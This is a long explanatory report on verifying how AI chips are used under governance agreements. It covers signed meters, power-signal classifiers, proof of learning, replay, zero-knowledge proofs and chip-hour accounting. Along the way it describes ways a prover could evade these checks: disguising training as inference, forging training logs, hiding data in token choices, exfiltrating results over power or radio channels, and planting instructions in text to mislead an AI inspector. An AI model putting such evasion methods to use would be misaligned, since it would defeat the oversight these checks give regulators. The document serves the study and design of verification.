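One stolen key also does less harm than in Intel's lottery, where a single broken enclave can win every round. In the example cluster, one false meter would affect 2,160 of the 21.6 million chip-hours. To hide a tenth of the cluster's work, the prover would have to break about 1,000 devices. A flaw in the shared firmware would be far more serious, because the prover could use it to falsify every meter at once.

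### Meters and computational proofs compared

| | Signed usage meter | Delay function or work puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The chip's normal activity | A fresh challenge |
| Output | A signed count of hours or operations | A solution that the verifier can check |
| Chip time used | Almost none | Nearly 5% for 400 matrix puzzles a week |
| Period covered | All the time the meter is running | Only the tests |
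| Machine identified | The device that holds the key | None |
| Main assumptions | The maker is honest and the owner cannot alter the device | The task has no shortcut and the verifier knows how fast machines can do it |
| Simplest way to cheat | Change the count or steal the key | Have another machine do the work |
| Hardware needed | New or modified devices | Existing GPUs |

The meter gives more useful information if the verifier can trust it. A regulator that buys from the same manufacturers as the companies it oversees, and can inspect their buildings, may be willing to trust the meter. Rival states have more reason to distrust the hardware, but a computational proof does not show either of them which machines did the work.

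IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a think-tank article, argues for new hardware partly on the grounds that software-only methods such as zero-knowledge proofs are still "egregiously expensive" for AI, and that adequate security is hard to achieve without hardware support. The first objection applies less to delay functions and puzzles, which take much less computation because they prove nothing about the AI workload itself.

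Running computations of known size could help a verifier check the meters. Inspectors could pick chips at random, disconnect them from other machines, and have each perform 1,000 multiplications of matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. This takes about 7.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the meter should rise by that amount. Firmware designed to cheat might detect the test and count correctly only while it lasted. Using a short stretch of ordinary training as the test would make this harder, because nothing obvious would distinguish the test from normal use.

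## What a proof of work leaves open about purpose

Even if a meter counts correctly and the verifier can tie it to a particular chip, it produces only a number. A timed puzzle gives even less information about the owner's work, because its solution concerns only the puzzle. Proofs of useful work use the owner's matrices in the puzzle, but the verifier does not learn where those matrices came from.

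### One total, many workloads

The example cluster performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Two rules of thumb give estimates of what else it could have done with that many operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

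| Workload | What 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover |
|---|---|
| Training one large model | 500 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens |
| Training many small models | About 320 models, each with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens |
| Serving customers | About 31 trillion tokens read or written by the large model |
| Generating training data | The same 31 trillion tokens, saved for another model to learn from |
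| Simulating the weather | More than three years of the cluster's time |

A verifier who also knew the dates could rule out the weather simulation. Weather simulations usually calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so the cluster could not have reached the total in 90 days. But some weather forecasts now come from neural networks, which rely on matrix multiplication as language models do, so they could fit both the total and the dates.

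Serving customers and generating training data can be identical computations. They differ in what the owner does with the generated text afterward, which no measurement of the chip can show.

### What a verifier can read from the computation

A verifier might ask several questions about purpose, each with an answer that depends less on the chip than the one before: what type of operations the chips performed, whether they were training a model or running one, which model it was, which data went into it, and what people used the results for.

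The type of operation is the easiest to determine. Multiplications followed by additions make up an unusually large share of the instructions in AI work. Ansari reports that classifiers using power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though only where the operator cooperated.

Training and inference also leave different physical traces. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly during the optimizer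 update, the part of each training step that changes the model's weights. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits this part.

The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For three of these disguises, a classifier trained on the other disguises, but not the one being tested, detected at least 99% of the recordings. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains only a small set of added weights and so has a shorter update. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, rising to at least 98% with an extra rule based on the dip in power.

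These are good results for a single GPU running one job at a time, but a meter for a whole building measures the sum of many jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models that sum as one dominant training run with smaller training runs and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in the background. In its comparison case, inference replaces the dominant run while the background jobs continue. Both cases include training, so the verifier has to work out whether one run is much larger than the rest.

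A model's weights distinguish it from every other model, and they are in the chip's memory while it runs, so a complete record of the computation would identify the model. The total number of operations would not be enough, because a developer can retrain a model to remove its safety restrictions without changing its size, and the new version performs the same number of operations per token as the old one.

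A verifier could in principle establish that a certain file went into a training run, for example by using a commitment the developer made beforehand. But evidence from the chip can't show whether the file contained stolen text or whether the people in it had agreed to its use.

A proof of work also doesn't show how a model's output is used. A model might explain to a doctor or a poisoner how a toxin affects the body, and the chip would do identical work for both. The text of the conversation would show the subject, and perhaps some signs of the reader's intentions, but not who the reader was or what they did next.

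### Matching rules to measurements

How much this matters depends on what the rule restricts.

| Rule | What the verifier has to know | Is a total enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all AI computation | Operations performed by every chip | Yes, if no chips are missing from the list |
| Duty to report large models | Operations that went into each model | Only if the total is below the threshold |
| Ban on large training runs | Size of the largest run, including runs split among sites | Only if the total is below the limit |
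| List of permitted models | Which models ran | No |
| Ban on certain uses | What people did with the results | No |

**Reporting thresholds.** The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the training of a single model. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Chapter V*, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to the National Law Review, an amending law passed in May postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties on the largest models.

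The cluster's total computation would not show whether its owner had to notify anyone. The same total could come from training one large model at about three times the 10²⁵ threshold or 320 small ones at about a hundredth of it each. If the total were below 10²⁵, no model trained entirely on those chips in that period could have crossed the threshold, but the verifier would still have to ask whether training had begun earlier or on other chips.

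The threshold may also be too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The example cluster would need about 293 days to reach it. As signed, the law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, so a verifier would have to keep tracking the model after its first training run. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and chips cannot measure revenue.

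A short-lived American rule was easier to check. Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required reporting of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast networking. The rule concerned capacity, so an inspector could have applied it by counting chips and examining the cables. The example cluster, with a peak of about 10¹⁹ operations a second, would have fallen well below the threshold.

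**Caps and bans on large runs.** A meter is best suited to enforcing a cap on all computation, since every operation counts toward the cap whatever its purpose. Many proposals instead limit the computation in a single training run. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early study of the guarantee processors described above, lists that option alongside limits on training dataset size and checks that certain kinds of data were not used. Counting operations would help verify the limit on computation but provide almost no evidence about the size of the dataset or the kinds of data used.

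*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could verify a ban on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state determined to evade the ban could spread a run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. If two such sites each reported 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, the verifier could not tell from the totals whether they had trained one model or two. Communication between the sites would be better evidence, since parts of the same run have to exchange updates.

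Scher and Thiergart therefore favour limiting communication directly. For example, inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry the text that customers send and receive but would be too slow for the updates of an ordinary large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but not access to the owner's code.

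Any fixed limit also weakens as developers find more efficient methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this progress may be rapid. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years a cap of 10²⁵ would allow abilities that had originally required 8 × 10²⁵. Even if the verifier's measurements were perfect, the cap would no longer restrict the abilities it was meant to restrict.

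**Permitted models and banned uses.** Cankaya lists sample rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would have to register each model and get it approved before using it, even internally. The agreement would also ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical or biological weapons. That last ban depends on who the user is, so even a full transcript might not show whether someone had broken it.

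Compute totals are useless for detecting such violations because the violations can use so little compute. Suppose somebody uses the 500-billion-parameter model to write a million propaganda posts of 300 tokens each. This takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about one part in 100,000 of the 90-day total. The example cluster could perform it in 76 seconds at its usual rate.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems designed to generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. To enforce this ban, a regulator would have to examine the system and its output, and perhaps its maker's intentions, and would learn nothing useful from how long the chips had run.

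### When training looks like use

Several of these rules assume that training and use are separate activities. This is doubtful for reinforcement learning, because training then includes inference to generate the model's attempts at tasks.

Suppose a developer has a model make 16 attempts at each task and trains it only on the best one. If the attempts are equally long, generating them takes 16 × 2 = 32 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen attempt, while training on that attempt takes six. Inference then makes up 84% of the computation in this training run.

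A classifier that looks for optimizer updates could miss reinforcement learning. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, defines a five-second stretch of the power signal as training only if it includes at least one complete optimizer step. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, developers currently update a model every few minutes during reinforcement learning. Most five-second stretches would therefore contain no update, and a classifier could correctly label each of them as inference during a large training run. If the developer made the updates in a hidden data centre, the chips generating attempts would never perform an update.

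Kimpson also tests a detector that needs no definition of training. It learns the power signal of the declared work alone and looks for departures from it. This should help when a hidden job differs physically from the declared one. It would probably help less if the owner declared serving customers with a model but secretly used a slightly updated copy of that model to generate attempts.

The purpose of a computation is sometimes decided only after it has run. A developer's model can answer a customer's question today, and the developer can decide next month to train on the conversation. If a law counts the generation of training data toward a model's total training computation, the work of producing that answer would then count as training, but a meter reading from the day of the answer could not have recorded it as such.

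Heavy use of inference causes a separate problem for training thresholds. Many models give better answers when they use more computation on each one, so training computation is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of the initial training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that future agreements may need to cover inference or later stages of training.

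### The dispute over coarse measures

Cankaya expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment", and wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of a permitted model for a banned purpose, and that a system that could detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training.

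The argument for coarser measures is that they require the prover to reveal less. A signed total discloses how much an owner computed, but nothing about its code, data or customers. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study, because states will use AI for military and intelligence work that they refuse to show a rival.

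Some measurements from outside the chip are detailed enough to expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' design and weights, and even users' text. A state might reasonably object to a foreign probe that samples its power supply ten million times a second. However, reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, so a verifier could agree to record much less. The experiment did not test whether the slower signal would still leak secrets.

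Coarse measures may also be available sooner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computation, and its allocation to training or inference, among what can be verified today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that rules on what data centres compute are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

The strongest argument for a total is that it limits cheating even if the verifier doesn't know what the computation was for. Suppose an agreement allowed the example cluster only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP every 90 days, and the verifier could trust the count. An owner who lied about every job would still need 180 days to put 10²⁵ FLOP into a model on those chips. The verifier would not have to distinguish training from inference, or attempts from answers.

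But such a cap would apply to every owner, whatever the computation was for. An honest owner who only wanted to serve hospitals would still lose 84% of the computation that the cluster performed in the original example. A cap high enough for ordinary commercial use would let a cheat use the same amount of computation for secret training. Detailed evidence of purpose would let an agreement restrict only the dangerous work, which is the main practical reason to accept the greater intrusion.

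The two sides are partly arguing about different agreements. Cankaya's objection is convincing for rules about particular models and uses, where the propaganda example shows that no total could be precise enough. It is less convincing for a low cap on all computation, because the total is what the parties agreed to limit. Cankaya also asks whether demanding evidence of every pass is "trying too much", and wants the equipment to add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware it monitors.

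## Identifying the workload by records, replay and zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier can find out what a chip computed by having the prover record its work, commit to the record, and later supply everything needed to repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. If the repetition, called a replay, gives the recorded result, that part of the record is probably true. In AI, the method began as a way to settle disputes about who had trained a model.

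### Proof of learning

Someone who steals a model has the same finished weights as its developer, so the weights alone can't show which of them trained it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the developer show the path that training took. Training changes a model's weights in a long series of steps, each of which uses a small batch of data. The developer keeps a log of the steps, and the verifier spot-checks it:

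1. **Log.** The developer records the starting weights, the settings and the order of the batches. Every so many steps it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
2. **Selection.** The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. **Replay.** For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and trains on the recorded batches.
4. **Comparison.** It accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint. It has to allow a small difference for rounding.

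Jia and colleagues consider a thief who has the finished model and all the training data, but not the developer's random choices, such as the order of the batches. They argue that working backward from the finished weights to a believable training path takes at least as much computation as training. The developer has to keep the log but can otherwise train as usual.

The log resembles a hash chain with saved intermediate values. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order, but once the checkpoints exist, different machines can repeat different segments at the same time. If the example cluster saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days, the log would have 2,160 segments, and repeating one would take 10,000 chip-hours. Shorter segments take less computation to repeat but need more storage. A checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model,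 with the extra data needed to resume training, can take about 8 terabytes. Hourly checkpoints would then fill 17 petabytes, and checkpoints every minute about an exabyte.

Unlike a hash chain, a training log is weak evidence of elapsed time, because a developer can speed up each step by adding chips. Comparing a replay with the log also requires a tolerance for small differences, so a forged log can pass with small errors that an exact hash check would reject.

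### Shavit's framework

Proof of learning shows that a log leads to a certain model. It doesn't show that the owner's chips trained nothing else. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, tried to close this gap by tying the logs to the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has three parts:

- **Weight snapshots.** At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware pauses it and hashes the part of the model in its memory. The chip stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The prover keeps the weights themselves.
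- **Training records.** For each snapshot, the prover must produce a full training log that leads to those weights. The verifier replays parts of it on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, so the data and weights stay confidential.
- **A chip register.** Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still has them and has not tampered with the firmware.

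The random timing matters because a prover that knew when the next snapshot was due could briefly load a harmless model.

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine 771 of them a year for a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would need to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

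The hardest part is checking the training records. A state hiding a forbidden run knows the true log and may be willing to pay for the training twice to produce a convincing false one, whereas a thief in a proof-of-learning dispute doesn't know the true log and wants to spend less than the developer did. Shavit defined this problem but didn't solve it. One suggested precaution is to start every run from weights generated from a short seed, so that a prover can't present one long run as several short ones. Another is to keep some of the verifier's tests secret.

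The scheme's design also leaves gaps. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it and run it on unmonitored consumer GPUs.

### Proof of training data

Later researchers broke the original proof of learning. Some designed artificial data that steers training from one chosen checkpoint to the next. Others falsified so few checkpoints that a verifier with only enough compute to replay a few segments would probably miss them. Checking a hash chain by sampling is unsafe for the same reason. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) responded to the second attack with a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

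The test relies on a language model's short-lived memory of its training data. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar unseen text, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage. For example, if these losses are 3.20 and 3.12, the memorisation is 0.08. The verifier takes 1% of the data in each segment and checks that memorisation of that data peaks at the checkpoint recorded for it in the log.

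This requires only running the model, and the new tests together take about 1.3% of the computation used in training, which would be about 280,000 chip-hours for the example cluster.

Choi and colleagues counter the artificial data by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. To steer the weights, a forger has to know where each passage will fall in the order. But changing one character of a passage changes the hash, and so the starting weights and the order, which prevents the forger from designing the data to fit the order.

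The researchers trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and tried several kinds of false record on it:

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined in the middle | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data before it |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation peak, although the loss on unseen text looked normal |
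| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data left out | Too few of the sampled passages showed a rise in memorisation |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The weights moved unusually far; the memorisation test found nothing |

In the last case, the researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data as computer code. The memorisation test can't detect additions because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. A prover that added a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape the other tests too, so the method can't rule out a small set of stolen texts or a hidden backdoor.

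The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of the data before the model has generated it. That is a serious gap for current models. The memorisation effect also appeared in the three Pythia models the researchers tested (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), and was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

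### Network taps and random challenges

These methods concern training, and Shavit's also needs special firmware. Cankaya's working paper instead collects evidence from the cables, so it can cover existing chips and any kind of workload. The basic device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. The verifier installs taps on every connection into and out of a group of servers, which might contain a few hundred accelerators. One customer request would then leave the following trail:

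1. **Commitment.** The request and the model's reply cross the boundary, mixed with other traffic. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it.
2. **Transmission.** The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same ones. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't sending out anything else.
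3. **Declaration.** The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the workload that each range of hashes belongs to.
4. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching traffic, together with the model and settings it used.
5. **Replay.** This material goes into an isolated auditing environment inside the prover's own data centre. At least three computer systems, trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party respectively, check the hashes and repeat the computation.
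6. **Screening.** The systems check whether the workload was training or inference, whether the model was on the permitted list, and whether the output suggests a banned use.
7. **Release.** If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

A prover that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the traffic matches but the replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties would need an agreed procedure to determine which.

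The three trusted systems have to be simple enough to secure, which makes them too slow to run a large model. Each can pass the work to ordinary, untrusted AI chips, as long as it sends them only the inputs. A compromised chip can't fake a match without access to the answer the prover claimed.

The prover's main worry is leakage. A verifier's device could deliberately return a wrong verdict, and the resulting disagreement would leak one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants a limit on how many such faults the parties will tolerate.

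The design suits inference better than training. A model serving customers can fit inside a small group of servers, and only text has to cross the boundary. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange huge volumes of data, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample some very fast links. No one has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite experts to find mistakes in it.

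### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction p of the prover's records are false and the verifier checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for a million. To detect a false rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

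A sample this small can deter a prover that would cheat only if it expected to go undetected. Cankaya assumes such a prover, which cryptographers call a covert adversary.

However, one per cent of the example cluster's 90-day total is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. In a fleet ten times the size, 300 clean checks would not rule out ten such runs. The number of inspections in Shavit's scheme increases with the size of the fleet because they are meant to detect a training run of a fixed size, which is a smaller share of a larger fleet's computation.

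The formula also treats all records alike. A prover could put its hidden work into a few very large records, so the verifier should choose each record with probability proportional to the computation it represents. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If checks missed half of the false records they examined, 300 checks would find at least one only 78% of the time when 1% of records are false.

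### Approximate replay

Repeating a language model's computation often gives slightly different numbers because of rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a model on the same prompt produced 80 different texts, even though the program always chose the highest-scoring token.

Karvonen and colleagues treat these differences as noise and test whether they are larger than rounding alone would cause. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and most serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to every score and taking the highest total. If the prover reveals the seed behind its random numbers, the verifier can add the same numbers, and an honest prover's choice will differ from the verifier's only when rounding changes which total is highest.

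Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "cat", 12.30 for "dog" and 9.00 for "fish". If the prover recorded "dog", rounding can explain the gap of 0.01, but if it recorded "fish", the gap of 3.31 is too large to come from rounding. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for machines whose records it knows to be genuine.

In tests with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working data at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model, the method could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the model's choices when the honest comparison group included different types of GPU,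 but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover.

Replay takes less computation than the original work because a GPU can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time, which is often three to five times as efficient.

The researchers also tested a more sensitive method, in which the prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. It detected the 4-bit copy from just two tokens. But a prover could write any text, run the model on it, and save a valid fingerprint, so a verifier still needs to compare tokens to show that the model chose the words.

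Any tolerance allows hidden messages. If a prover could choose freely between two tokens at one position in fifty, it could encode one bit at each such position. In a usage study that Cankaya cites, a tenth of the tokens in an average request were output. At that rate, the example cluster's 31 trillion tokens would include about 3.1 trillion output tokens, enough to carry nearly 8 gigabytes of hidden data.

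### Exact replay

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of this apparent noise is predictable. It comes from the order of the additions, which usually follows from a few facts that the prover can record:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the prover split the model among its chips
- the software versions
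- the batch size, meaning the number of requests the GPU processed together, at each step

When Cankaya held these fixed, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Modern inference programs rarely use these routines.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of an NVIDIA chip. For one of the two main kinds of block in a 4-billion-parameter model, its results exactly matched those of four GPU types (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the other kind, which handles attention, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

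A verifier can also use exact numbers to detect undeclared work. If the prover slips a hidden request into a batch, the batch size changes, and the GPU may choose a different routine that gives the declared requests different rounding errors. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use routines that give the same result at every batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines that leave a trace of hidden requests.

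Rounding errors are weaker evidence of which hardware did the work, because the emulator produces an H100's exact numbers without an H100, although it is far too slow to replace one in practice.

Replay on server processors is fast enough for spot checks. Replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Three large server processors could do this in a day, or perhaps 30 processors if the extra work of emulation is included. If 0.1% of the records were false, that many checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

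Exact replay is better where it works, because any mismatch is a clear failure and the prover has no tolerance to exploit. Approximate replay remains useful when the prover's software is unknown or varied. Cankaya tested only inference, and some routines used in training still add numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic replacements for these routines exist, and some leading developers already prefer them.

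### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Replay requires a place where the verifier's machines can handle the prover's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need, because the prover would do all the work on its own machines and send only the proof.

The prover translates the computation into equations on whole numbers modulo a large prime, which a correct run satisfies, and commits to the model's weights and the intermediate results. The verifier tests the equations at random points, much as Freivalds' test checks a matrix product with a random vector. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each value appears in a public table. Additional masking hides the weights.

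The usual baseline is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. On one A100 GPU, it took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes less than a second. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. In a working paper, Cankaya instead assumes one proof for the whole finished text, as in replay, which would take about 13 minutes.

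At that speed, three GPUs could make the 300 proofs for a basic audit in a day. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 could make about 11,000 a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, but this estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar proofs to audit a finished model. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. A regulator could, for example, use this to check that a secret model refuses dangerous requests, but it would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model.

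Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens took 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check. The proving time is not directly comparable with zkLLM's 803 seconds, because the text was a quarter as long and the researchers timed the main operations separately instead of proving a complete pass.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proving that a model came from a declared training run is much harder, because the proof must cover a forward pass, a backward pass and an update for every step. VeriLoRA, a system for low-rank fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model. A large training run can have millions of steps, each more demanding than a low-rank fine-tuning step. A 2025 estimate put the overhead of proving a full run at about 500,000 times the computation used for training.

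Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), argue that this estimate assumes the wrong approach. They would prove only a random sample of the run and combine the proofs with taps and replay. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design. During training, the developer's chips hash some of the intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step on its GPUs and proves that the results match the earlier hashes and that a sample of the operations is correct.

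The proof would also cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. Earlier systems prove computations on a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which slightly changes the results. These changes are acceptable for a single answer but not for showing that a particular training run took place.

Much of the proposal is still a forecast:

| Part of the proposal | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
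| Making training exactly repeatable | Reported: 1.6% to 8.2% slower, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | Reported: 1.6% to 3.3% slower; projected: 0.5% to 1.5% with better software |
| Total slowdown for a 405-billion-parameter model | Projected: about 2% to 10% |
| Proofs of the GPU's own arithmetic for a full run | Designed, not yet measured |
| A deployable proof of concept | Projected: about 36 months away |

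The projected slowdown excludes the computation needed to make the proofs. It also leaves out a common way of training large models, in which the chips in a server share the work of each layer. Making that method exactly repeatable currently reduces the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have only proposed a fix. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the largest recent models. The researchers list 13 open problems in all, so their title is better read as an argument that the goal is reachable than as a report of success.

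### Misuse and missing records

A perfect replay can establish that a permitted model wrote a certain text, but not whether the text served a banned purpose. Cankaya's working paper would leave that judgment to software in the auditing environment, including AI models that read the material and return a verdict. One protocol that Cankaya cites limits the AI inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. This protects the prover's secrets, but a cheating prover could still plant instructions in the text to mislead the inspector. The verifier can re-examine old records with newer software, and the prover can't know in advance what that software will detect. However, software can't detect what a user did with the text after it left the data centre.

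Replay also tests only the records it is given. A prover could declare every customer request truthfully and run a secret job on the same chips, and every sampled record would still replay correctly. The taps make this harder, because the secret job's results have to leave somehow and the prover would have to explain the traffic. But the results could instead leave as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a channel could carry about a gigabyte in 90 days, enough for the weights of a small model. Timed memory tests might reveal the memory that a secret job takes up, but only on chips that the verifier knows about. Taps and replay also can't cover chips in an undeclared building.

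## Accounting for every chip-hour in a data centre

A verifier can compare the declared jobs with the total time the chips were available, which limits how much could be missing from the operator's records. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks it, and the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

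The account can be written as:

chip-hours available = declared work + test time + proven idle time + unexplained remainder

The total chip-hours are the number of chips in the inventory multiplied by the hours in the period. Replay or zero-knowledge proofs support the figure for declared work. Test time is the time chips spend on delay functions, work puzzles and memory challenges. Idle time counts as proven only if the verifier has evidence of it, such as a power measurement or a memory-exhaustion protocol. Subtracting declared work, test time and proven idle time from the total leaves the unexplained chip-hours. Any hidden job on these chips has to fit within that remainder, unless the prover has falsified one of the other figures.

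### Where the account fits

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four questions. The methods described so far can help with three of them:

| Question | Sources of evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Replay and zero-knowledge proofs |
| Did that work obey the rules? | Tests of the declared models, data and outputs |
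| Did known clusters also do undeclared work? | The chip-hour account, supported by meters, network taps, memory tests and timed puzzles |
| Do any unknown clusters exist? | Sales records, inspections and intelligence |

Delay functions help mainly with the third question, when a GPU that should be idle runs many of them at once.

The framework builds on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes regular inspections of declared accounts of nuclear material and a separate effort to rule out secret facilities.

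Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a prover will cheat where it is least likely to get caught. A prover could also combine small violations, doing part of a forbidden run in the unexplained hours of a known cluster and the rest in a hidden one. They suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

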